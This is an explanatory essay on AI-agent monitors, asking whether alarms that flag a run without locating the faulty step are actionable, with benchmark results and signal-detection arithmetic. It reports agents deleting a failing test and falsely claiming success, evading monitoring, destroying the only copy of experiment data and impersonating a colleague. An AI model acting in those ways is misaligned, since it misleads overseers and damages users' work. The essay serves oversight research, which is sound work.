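# Are monitor alarms that cannot say where the problem is actionable?

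## What is an alarm without a location, and what would make it actionable?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by itself. It reads files, edits code, runs tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. When nobody has time to read the full record of that work, a second program, called a monitor, can read it and report anything that looks wrong. Suppose an agent has taken 40 steps to repair a bug in a company's payment software, and the monitor gives the record a suspicion score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company wants a person to look at anything above 0.8, so a reviewer receives the score and the 40-step record. The score doesn't show whether the agent switched off a failing test at step 12, made up a result in its closing summary, or did nothing wrong.

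The second program is a monitor, and its report is an alarm. A person or a simple rule doing the same job is also a monitor. A run is the full record of an agent's work on one task. It consists of steps, each made up of a thought, an action and the action's result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides runs this way. Its runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reach 200. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), one set of coding runs averages 119.7 steps. A run of forty steps is therefore ordinary, and possibly short.

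Checking only whether an agent finished its task can miss damage it did along the way, so someone also has to look at the run itself. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. But reading everything gets expensive quickly. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models that did much of the reading.

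Monitors differ in how much of a run they are given. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors that look for agents cheating on a task, and has them judge each saved run as a whole. In one condition, the monitor receives only the task and the agent's final report; in another, it also receives the complete log of actions and results. Without the log, even a skilled monitor has no steps to point to. With it, a monitor could in principle name a step, but the reviewer will get only a verdict on the whole run if that is all the designer asks for.

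A monitor's hit rate is the share of runs with a problem on which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free runs on which it raises one. The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a problem, and it depends on the agents and their work, not the monitor. These three rates determine the predictive value, which is the share of alarms raised on runs that do contain a problem.

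*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on agent runs. By the labels in its test set, about 148 runs in every 1,000 contained an anomaly, a base rate of 14.8%. The detector caught about 120 of those, a hit rate of 81%. It flagged 182 runs per 1,000 in total, so the other 62 or so alarms fell on the 852 sound runs, a false-alarm rate of about 7%. About 120 of the 182 alarms were therefore correct, a predictive value of roughly two thirds.

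The hit rate is the share of problems that raise an alarm, while the predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and people often confuse the two. The false-alarm rate can also mislead, because it depends on which harmless runs are counted. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports false alarms separately for runs in which the agent failed honestly and runs in which it succeeded honestly. A monitor that mistakes incompetence for cheating could raise few false alarms on the successes and many on the failures.

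None of these numbers measures how well a monitor locates the problem. A monitor could have a perfect hit rate and no false alarms and still leave the reviewer to search 40 steps for the problem.

### Grades of location

An alarm can locate a problem at different levels of detail, by identifying a run, a stretch of the run, a single step, or the cause. It can succeed at one level and give no information at the next.

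*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent's task included updating a program's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. The agent could not get one test to work and removed it. It noted the removal in its private reasoning, then reported in its summary that it had converted the tests. An alarm might flag only the session, out of thousands, or it might narrow the problem to the stretch in which the agent worked on the tests. If the alarm marks a single step, the right step depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor built to find the first thing to go wrong should mark the deletion, while one built to find dishonest reports should mark the summary. Neither mark explains why the agent deleted the test, which an engineer would want to know before changing the agent's instructions.

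Researchers have built test sets at several of these grades. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels stretches of a run as error or non-error. Its 1,000 runs come from agents that search for information and draw conclusions from it, and it includes a run only if the boundaries of the faulty stretch are stable enough to grade against. Test sets that locate individual steps usually target the first mistake, but their definitions differ. Rahman and colleagues define it as the earliest step at which the agent commits to a decision that is wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution. *TRAJDEBUG* defines it as the earliest step that directly causes the failure. If an agent makes a mistake, repairs it, and then fails because of something else, the repaired mistake comes first under Rahman and colleagues' definition but does not count under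 *TRAJDEBUG*'s, because it did not cause the failure.

The possible locations of a failure can be close together or far apart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) lists several markers for the failure in each of its runs. In one 47-step run, they fall at steps 19, 19, 22 and 27, close enough that a reviewer sent to any of them would soon find the others. In one 100-step run, they fall at steps 14, 44, 56 and 91, and there is no single right step to report until somebody decides what the location will be used for.

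Human annotators agree fairly well once they share a definition. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two people working independently agreed on whether a run contained a mistake with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, and on which step it occurred at with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement). So there is usually a location to find, even though the best of the six AI judges they tested found it in under a third of runs. Causes are harder to agree on. Two AI models that sorted the mistakes by kind reached a kappa of 0.66 on the broad family but only 0.30 on the exact category.

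Part of the difficulty is that errors lead to more errors. One wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and the most common mistakes, invalid actions, mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. An alarm that marks an invalid action at step 30 correctly locates the faulty step, but the decision that led to it may have come at step 9.

Some failures have no location at a given level of detail. Rahman and colleagues set aside runs that fail diffusely, with no decisive mistake anywhere. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, deal with violations that cannot be pinned to a single run. These become visible only when an auditor compares several runs, as when someone spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

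An alarm without a location, as used here, flags a run without identifying any part of it. Examples from other fields are a hospital score that flags a patient without indicating what is wrong, and software that calls an X-ray abnormal without marking where. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides the upkeep of agents into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. The reviewer with the score of 0.91 receives the result of anomaly detection and has to locate the root cause alone before starting on resolution.

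### What "actionable" means

An alarm is actionable when it gives its receiver good reason to do something they would not otherwise have done. If the payment company already has an engineer read every run in full, the score of 0.91 changes nothing, even when it is right. It also changes nothing if so few such scores are correct that it makes sense to close the case unread. Even a credible score may not help someone whose only remedy is to undo one bad edit, because they need to know which edit to undo. Other responses, such as discarding the run and starting again, don't require a location.

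The definition says "good reason" because people don't always respond to alarms as they should. A tired reviewer may ignore a well-founded alarm, and a nervous one may stop work at every worthless alarm. Neither response shows whether the alarm was useful. A designer still has to care about how people do respond as well as how they should.

Chemical plants and refineries faced this problem well before AI agents existed. When each alarm was a lamp on a wall panel, wiring and space limited the number. Digital control systems let engineers add an alarm by typing in a threshold, and they added far too many. The industry's answer includes two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the international standard IEC 62682, whose first edition adapted it. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm,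 which covers sounds or visual signals that alert the operator to faulty equipment, a process that has strayed from its normal course, or an "abnormal condition requiring a timely response". An older white paper, Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010), quotes the same definition without the word "timely", but both versions require a response.

Practitioners read this as a rule about which alarms to leave out. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, engineers should not provide an alarm if the operator has no need to respond. exida's *Alarm Management*, a guide from a firm that advises plants on their alarms, attributes the "timely" version to both standards and adds that there must be a defined response that returns the process to a safe or productive state.

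The definition does not mention location. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) gives the alarm system the job of notifying operators and supporting their response, and its model of the operator treats diagnosis as a separate stage between detecting a problem and responding to it. Some of the searching is therefore the operator's work. But this comparison makes AI monitors look slightly better than they are, because a plant alarm typically starts from a measurement at a known point. A high-level alarm on a tank leaves little doubt about which tank it is, even if nobody yet knows why it is filling, whereas a score for a whole run doesn't indicate which part of the run to check. By the industrial test, a bare score can still count as an alarm if the company has decided beforehand what the reviewer does on receiving one, but even an accurate score does not count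 if it only appears on a dashboard.

exida makes one more point that carries over: the signal has to be meant for the operator, and information for an engineer or a manager does not qualify. Whether an alarm is actionable depends on who receives it.

Whether an alarm needs a location depends on what the people who hear it have to do. Suppose a ten-storey office building has a single fire bell. The people inside can act on it at once, because they should leave wherever the fire is. Knowing the floor might help them choose a staircase, but they should not wait to find out. The bell also gives firefighters enough reason to drive to the building. When they arrive, the bell is as accurate as before, but they have to search the building unless they know the floor and room.

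In the coding run, too, what people need from an alarm depends on their job. Whoever decides whether the new payment code goes live tonight can hold it back based on the score alone. The engineer who has to repair the code needs to know which step went wrong, and whoever wants to stop the agent from doing it again needs to know the cause. In a small company, one reviewer may do all of this. That reviewer can hold the code back as soon as the alarm goes off, but then has to search for the step and the cause.

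### A company with 10,000 runs a day

How strong a reason an alarm gives for acting depends on how common problems are and how accurate the monitor is. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, each 40 steps long. Twenty runs contain a serious problem, a base rate of 0.2%. The monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and each alarm consists of only a run number and a score.

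On an average day, the monitor flags 18 of the 20 bad runs and about 200 of the 9,980 sound ones. About one in twelve of these roughly 218 alarms is true.

Real base rates can be much higher than the one in this example. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions each. A company that counted either behaviour as a serious problem would have about 200 bad runs a day instead of 20, and a much larger share of its alarms would be true.

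The example assumes a better monitor than the detector from Liu and colleagues, which had a lower hit rate, 81%, and a false-alarm rate more than three times as high. *Hacking or Just Failing?* uses a main criterion for a successful monitor that allows false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, ten times the rate in the example. With a monitor at that limit, a company with many agents that fail honestly would get far more than 218 alarms a day, each covering 40 steps with no indication of which ones to check.

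## How well can AI monitors say where a run went wrong?

### Why the step may be missing

Each of the invented company's 218 daily alarms came with a run number and a score. Whether the company could also get a step number depends on how its monitor produces the score.

When a language model reads a whole run and returns one verdict, the obvious remedy is to also ask it which step went wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It paired 1,505 examples of AI misbehaviour with 1,505 harmless answers to the same requests and ran 22 language models over them as monitors. In one condition, the monitor answered only yes or no. In the other, a monitor that answered yes also had to quote the passage that showed the misbehaviour.

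For open violations of safety rules, such as insecure code, the monitors that had to quote evidence missed fewer violations but raised far more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suspect that requiring evidence encourages a monitor to read too much into text that is easy to quote. The requirement helped little with answers influenced by a misleading hint, probably because the hint's influence spreads through the whole answer. A team that adds "name the step" to its monitor's instructions may therefore get different alarms and should remeasure the false-alarm rate.

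A probe has a different problem. As a language model processes text, every token produces a long list of numbers inside the model, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as dishonesty, from those numbers. A 40-step run yields thousands of these lists and the company wants one score, so the probe has to pool them. The simplest way is to average. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $w$ holds the probe's weights, the pooled score is

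$$s = w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t.$$

The right-hand side is an average of one reading per token, so an engineer could print the individual readings. But averaging dilutes a short problem. If 39 steps read 0 and one step of the same length reads 8, the run scores 0.2, the same as a run in which every step reads 0.2. And if the developers had only whole-run labels to train on, nothing in the training forced the high readings to fall on the faulty step. They could fall on the agent's closing apology instead. A probe that uses the highest reading rather than the average can report where that reading occurred, but that may be the wrong place for the same reason. If the probe applies a further non-linear calculation to the average, the score no longer splits into one reading per token.

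An anomaly detector knows even less about the problem. It learns what normal cases look like and reports how far a new case lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is the set of measurements for the new case, $\mu$ is their average over normal cases, and $\Sigma$ records how the measurements normally vary together. A large $D$ means that the combination is unusual. It doesn't identify a step, and it doesn't establish that anything bad happened. An agent that switches to an unfamiliar programming language might well lie further from normal than one that quietly deletes a test.

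Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to a model's internal activations. It is meant to catch cases in which a model reaches its output in an unusual way, even when the output looks fine to a supervisor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag inputs that differed substantially from the training cases, so that people could investigate or discard them. Some detectors distinguished these inputs well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues think the methods may suit low-stakes uses for now. Even if a detector worked everywhere, it would only flag the input, and the person who received the alarm would still have to do the whole investigation, including working out what kind of problem to look for.

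### The TRAVERSE benchmark

Of these monitors, the language model that reads the run has the best chance of naming a step. Rahman and colleagues used their benchmark, TRAVERSE, to measure how often it names the right one. They drew the benchmark from a collection of 2,518 runs. They took 1,851 computer-terminal runs and 565 software-repair runs from existing collections, and produced the other 102 by having eight models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families analyse bioinformatics data.

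Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run. A third settled their disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that stayed in dispute. A mistake had to be a thought or action of the agent's own that committed it to something, so merely reading a file did not count. The two annotators agreed fairly well, as described earlier. For the science runs, they saw suggestions from AI models but were told to check every step regardless. These suggestions could have pulled the human labels towards the answers AI judges tend to give, and the judges did best on the science runs.

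Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps from this collection, dropping malformed runs and balancing failed runs against correct ones. A mistake occurs in 885 of the runs. The median first mistake comes at about step 14 in software repair and step 7 in terminal work, but the positions vary widely, so a monitor can't do well by always guessing the same step.

Six language models then acted as judges. Each judge received the task, the full run with numbered steps and a definition of an error, and had to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs in which each judge's answer matched the human label exactly, and the percentage in which it came within three steps.

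| Judge | Software: exact | Software: within 3 | Computer use: exact | Computer use: within 3 | Science: exact | Science: within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 46 | 30 | 53 | 58 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12 | 31 | 32 | 54 | 50 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 17 | 25 | 42 | 39 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 49 | 32 | 54 | 63 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 31 | 28 | 47 | 37 | 84 |
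| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19 | 32 | 23 | 40 | 53 | 84 |

No judge found the exact step where the run went wrong in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The science scores are higher, but only 38 science runs contain a mistake, so one run changes a score by 2.6 percentage points.

GPT-5.5's accuracy at locating the mistake in software runs rises from 22% to 49% when guesses within three steps count as correct. These near misses are useful, since a reviewer would rather read seven steps than the 28 in an average run. But seven steps are a quarter of that run, so a blind guess would also count as correct up to 25% of the time, and GPT-5.5's advantage over guessing is much smaller than it first appears.

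Claude Opus 4.6 scores 17% on software, below even the blind guess, because it reported no mistake in 68% of the faulty runs and so couldn't name the right step in them. The table therefore mixes two failures, missing the problem and misplacing it. Only the second matters to a reviewer who has just received an alarm. Dividing the exact score by the hit rate isolates it, giving the share of true alarms that name the right step. On software, this share is 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27% for GPT-5.5, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. On computer use, all six judges fall between 27% and 34%. When one of these judges correctly raises an alarm about a coding or terminal run, the step number it gives is wrong more often than right.

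The same judges did better at telling whether a run contained a mistake. The best of them reached an F1 score, which combines hit rate and predictive value, of 70% on software and 88% on computer use. The second figure is higher partly because three quarters of the computer-use runs contained a mistake.

All six judges now have stronger successors, so the table may understate what the newer models can do. But it would be risky to infer how much better they are at this task from their general abilities. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the smaller Google model, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on computer use, and Scout, a very small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this one job, located mistakes better than the large judges they compared it with.

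### Do longer runs hide mistakes better?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that finding where a run went wrong gets harder as runs get longer. GPT-5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 steps on the science runs, which are around ten steps long, and by 6.9 steps on the software runs. But the science and software runs differ in more than length, and a wrong answer can miss by more steps in a longer run. They also state that the effect holds within each kind of task, but the paper has only a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

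Other benchmarks show similar results. In *TRAJDEBUG*, seven language models found the decisive step in 42% to 53% of 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 7% to 17% of 86 coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. Here too, the runs differ in the kind of work as well as in length. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods, all tested with the same mid-sized model, identified that step 13% of the time.

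In one exception, length alone did not stop a tool from finding where runs went wrong, at least under favorable conditions. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, built a tool that diagnoses failed coding runs and tested it on 102 of them, which averaged 52 steps. It named the right step in 47% of the runs with 53 to 70 steps and in 55% of those with 71 or more. These cases were unusually clean because, from 500 candidates, the team kept only runs with a clear task and exactly one failing test. The tool also received the output of that test, which contains a good deal of information about what went wrong.

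The position of the mistake mattered more. When the decisive error fell in the first fifth of a run, TrajAudit found it only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the language model inside it. For errors near the middle, the figure was 54% to 57%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an error in the middle has sound steps before it and bad ones after it, so the change is visible. But if the agent misreads a bug report at step 1 and believes that the user wants a new function, every later step makes sense given the misreading, and no step looks like the point where the run went wrong. The tool tends to pick a later step, where the bad plan first shows up in code. Of its wrong answers, 81% came too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong at the step such a tool names would do better to read backwards from it than forwards.

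The annotators' labels look trustworthy. In a sample of 30 runs, they replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue from there, and all 30 runs then succeeded. Correcting the marked step was therefore enough in these runs, though another step could also have been at fault.

Early errors may be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude, a language model, to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their origins. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was another 67% of the run. These figures depend on Claude's ability to locate errors, which is the kind of ability this section examines. In 37 of the 88 runs that had human labels, Claude put the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive. The study defines the origin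 as the earliest step at which the run deviated in a way that led to the failure, whereas the human label marks the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

In the *TRAJDEBUG* runs, by contrast, decisive errors often come in the middle or later, because the agents spend the early steps questioning a customer or exploring a code base before committing to anything. How many of a company's failures fall in the hard early steps probably depends on the kind of work its agents do.

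### Other errors around the decisive one

Long runs rarely contain just one error, and this may be the harder problem. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators marked every faulty step in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the other 331. Another 31% persisted to the end without being decisive, and 7% were never repaired but made no difference. In one case, the agent counted four search results as two, but nothing it did afterwards depended on the count.

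A monitor that could spot every one of these errors but couldn't tell which of them mattered would pick the decisive one roughly one time in eight. To do better, it has to check whether the agent later undid each error, which means connecting steps that may be far apart. If it flags a repaired error instead, the reviewer will find a real mistake there and could easily stop looking.

Having many errors in a run also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because several steps may be valid answers to where it went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that a judge is marked wrong if it blames a valid step other than the labeled one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how much this can affect scores. Many of the failures it studies are omissions, in which the agent never does something it should have done. The labels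 place an omission at the point where the agent gives up, usually the end of the run. On one set of retail tasks, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse as a judge because it tended to pick an earlier root cause, which many engineers would consider the better answer. Once it was told that the give-up point was what counted, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another, still below the rule's accuracy.

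Benchmark scores can also overstate a judge's ability. On all three benchmarks that *Auditing Failure Attribution* examined, a simple predictor that never checks one step against another matched or beat GPT-4.1, so a good score on such benchmarks is weak evidence that the judge followed the run at all.

These problems affect TRAVERSE less, because its first mistakes are spread out and its judges had the definition in their instructions, so its low scores probably reflect a real weakness. I would not conclude much from a difference of a few points between two judges, because the human annotators did not always agree either.

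The difficulty of deciding which step went wrong is also why Yang and colleagues tested only detection. Researchers lack test sets with fully verifiable labels even for whether an answer contains misbehaviour, and using yes-or-no verdicts minimises ambiguity in the labels. Yang and colleagues add that they chose this method for their tests and don't mean to imply that monitoring in practice is a yes-or-no matter.

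The evidence on monitors for misbehaviour is mostly about detection, while the evidence on location comes from agents that made honest mistakes. A step where an agent misbehaves need not be one where it makes a mistake. Rahman and colleagues also searched their runs for unsafe actions, such as deleting data that the task gave no reason to delete, and found 65. Of these, 54% fell on steps that the human labels mark as correct. A judge that always finds the first mistake could therefore still miss an unsafe action.

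### Detection and location as separate skills

Before agents were common, researchers noticed a gap between spotting a flaw and explaining it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) compared how well language models could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well they could describe the flaws in writing. It concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their written critiques. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen et al., 2024) found that the models of the time struggled to find even clear-cut logical mistakes in a chain of reasoning.

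More recent work on medical text shows the two skills coming apart in both directions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, took 300 sound statements based on medical research, had a language model insert exactly one error into each, and recorded where it went. They then ran detectors that break a statement into pieces and rank the pieces by suspicion. Large pieces have an unfair advantage here, because a whole sentence overlaps the error by luck more often than a short phrase does. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract what luck would achieve:

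$$\text{lift} = P(\text{top-ranked piece overlaps the error}) - P(\text{random piece overlaps the error}).$$

One of the detectors, AdaTriple, turns text into triples of subject, relation and object ("this drug", "treats", "that disease") and checks each triple. Developers often promote such designs as explainable because each verdict is tied to a specific claim. AdaTriple came second of five at detecting errors, with an F1 of 0.609 against the winner's 0.611. On location, its top-ranked triple overlapped the error in 39.3% of statements, compared with 36.0% for a random triple. That lift of 3.3 points is too small to distinguish from chance. A much simpler method, which checks each clause against the source, had a lift of 20.3 points.

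AdaTriple can point only at content it has turned into a triple, and in about 41% of the statements no triple covered the error. The comparison is limited because the detection scores come from different data than the location scores, and because none of the five detectors was especially good, which makes second place a modest result. But Chen and colleagues built AdaTriple themselves and had good reason to hope for a better result. A monitor that displays a specific claim next to its alarm may still be choosing that claim no better than at random.

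The opposite pattern appears in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026), which gave 15 language models pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence. For example, one note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other the right one. The model saw each note separately, decided whether it contained an error, and quoted its evidence. A pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the bad note and cleared the good one. A model that flips a coin for each note gets 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the bad notes but cleared only 7% of the good ones, and it got fewer than 5% of pairs right.

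The evidence the models quoted was much better than their verdicts. On the main English test set, Zhang and Beheshti looked at the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. In 69% of them, on average, the evidence quoted from the bad note overlapped the sentence with the error, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38%, the model pointed to the critical sentence in both notes.

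Zhang and Beheshti come close to saying that these models can locate errors but not judge them. They also allow that the models may only have learned where errors tend to be, since the sentence that names the diagnosis or the bacterium is the most prominent one in many notes. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, the one proprietary model in the study, got 42% of pairs right on the same test set. Whichever explanation is right, a false alarm that quotes a plausible sentence looks just like a true one to the person receiving it, and the quotation may make the alarm harder to dismiss.

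### Failures that have no single place

Many failed runs have no single decisive mistake for a monitor to find. Rahman and colleagues found none in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. The share was 50% in software repair, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. In these runs, several weak decisions added up to a failure, but none was clearly wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

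This makes the scores in the table less useful in practice, because they cover only runs with a first mistake. Out of 100 failed software runs, about 50 would have a first mistake. If the benchmark rates carry over, the best judge would identify it in about 13. For computer use, the figure would be about 18 out of 100 failed runs.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a case that shows what such failures can look like. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The researchers chose the decision to rename the account as the starting point of the failure. But the damage also depended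 on the agent messaging the wrong person, believing that Alex had received the message, and never checking during those 81 turns. An alarm that marked only the renaming would leave out most of what an engineer would want to fix.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the agents' steps. In the same study, 26 of the 58 failed runs scanned from a widely used benchmark had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For most of these runs, human labelers still blamed one of the other agents.

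Medical text has the same problem. Chen and colleagues had three models mark the faulty passage in 40 of the errors that language models had made unprompted. The three models agreed closely, but a human expert checked 18 of the marked passages and accepted only one. Most of the errors reversed the source's overall conclusion, so there were no particular words to mark. Close agreement between AI monitors on an error's location is therefore poor evidence that the location is right, or that the error has a specific location.

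A monitor instructed to give a step number will usually give one even for failures that can't be traced to a single step. Its designer can at least allow "no single step" as an answer, which would be correct for about two in five failed runs, by the count in TRAVERSE.

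## What does signal detection theory say such an alarm is worth?

Many alarms reach the reviewer with no step number, or with one that is probably wrong. Signal detection theory can be used to work out how useful these alarms still are. Psychologists first used it to study how well people tell a faint tone from silence. Researchers have since applied it to lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection, where someone also has to answer yes or no from uncertain evidence.

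### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a monitor gives every run a suspicion score. Bad runs score higher on average, but scores vary within both groups, so some sound runs outscore some bad ones. Wherever the company sets its threshold, it will flag some sound runs and miss some bad ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with two bell curves. Applied to a monitor, the example has scores that average 0 for sound runs and 2 for bad runs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 0.5 catches 93% of the bad runs and flags 31% of the sound ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts false alarms to 7% of the sound runs, but catches only 69% of the bad ones. Moving the threshold always improves one rate at the expense of the other, so improving both requires a monitor that separates the two groups better.

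The theory measures the separation and the threshold with two different numbers. Let $H$ be the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.9)=1.28$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At 0, the monitor can't distinguish bad runs from sound ones. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative $c$ means that the monitor raises alarms readily, and a positive $c$ means that it raises them sparingly. In the example, $d'$ is 2 at both thresholds, while $c$ moves from −0.5 to +0.5.

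The invented company's monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which give a $d'$ of 3.3 and a $c$ of 0.4. The detector from Liu and colleagues has a $d'$ of about 2.3.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it ranges from 0.5 for a monitor that raises alarms at random to 1 for a perfect one.

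Calculating $d'$ from a single pair of rates assumes that both groups have bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful, and a single pair of rates can't test it. A company whose monitor returns a score can test it by trying several thresholds and plotting the resulting pairs of rates. If the monitor returns only yes or no, the company has to accept the assumption untested.

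### From hit rate to predictive value

The reviewer wants to know how likely it is that the flagged run is bad. If $b$ is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.9}{0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.998 \times 0.02} \approx 0.083.$$

Writing the calculation in odds separates the monitor's effect from how often the agents produce bad runs. Before the alarm, the odds that a run is bad are 1 to 499. The alarm multiplies them by $H/F$, which is 45, giving odds of about 1 to 11, or the one true alarm in twelve from the running example. So even after an alarm, the run is probably fine. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about one unflagged run in 4,900 is bad.

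Improving the hit rate would barely help. Even if the monitor caught all 20 bad runs, 91% of its alarms would still be false. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the predictive value to 15%. The company could also raise the monitor's threshold until half the alarms were true. That would cut the alarms from 218 a day to about 25, but the monitor would catch only 12 of the 20 bad runs. This estimate relies on the far tails of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to follow them. If 2% of runs were bad, as Zhang found for some kinds of misbehaviour, the original threshold would give 180 true alarms and 196 false ones.

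Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network whose computers log a million records a day. Every ten records make up one event, so there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. Even if a detector catches every attack, only about 2% of its alarms are true when its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, the rate must be about 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

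Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a detector. The number of false alarms should be judged against the number of attacks expected, rather than the number of harmless events. He also doubted that a security officer would keep investigating alarms when half of them were false, even if there were few enough to check them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of industrial plant operators.

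An alarm with a low predictive value can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, but a company that ignores them all gets no benefit from its detector. A one-in-twelve chance of a serious fault in payment software could well justify delaying the release by an hour, though it would not justify deleting the agent's work.

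### What the TRAVERSE scores imply

The theory also changes how to interpret the TRAVERSE results. Rahman and colleagues report each judge's precision (its predictive value on the benchmark) and recall (its hit rate). They don't report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them because the software part of the benchmark contains 306 faulty runs and 294 sound ones.

GPT-5.5 has a recall of 82.0%, so it flagged 251 of the faulty runs. With a precision of 60.9%, it must have flagged 412 runs, of which 161 were sound. That is a false-alarm rate of 55%. The same arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 97 hits and 50 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 17%. The table shows all six judges. The figures for DeepSeek and Qwen have small rounding uncertainties because their percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of runs.

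| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 34% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 55% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 0.5 | +0.7 |

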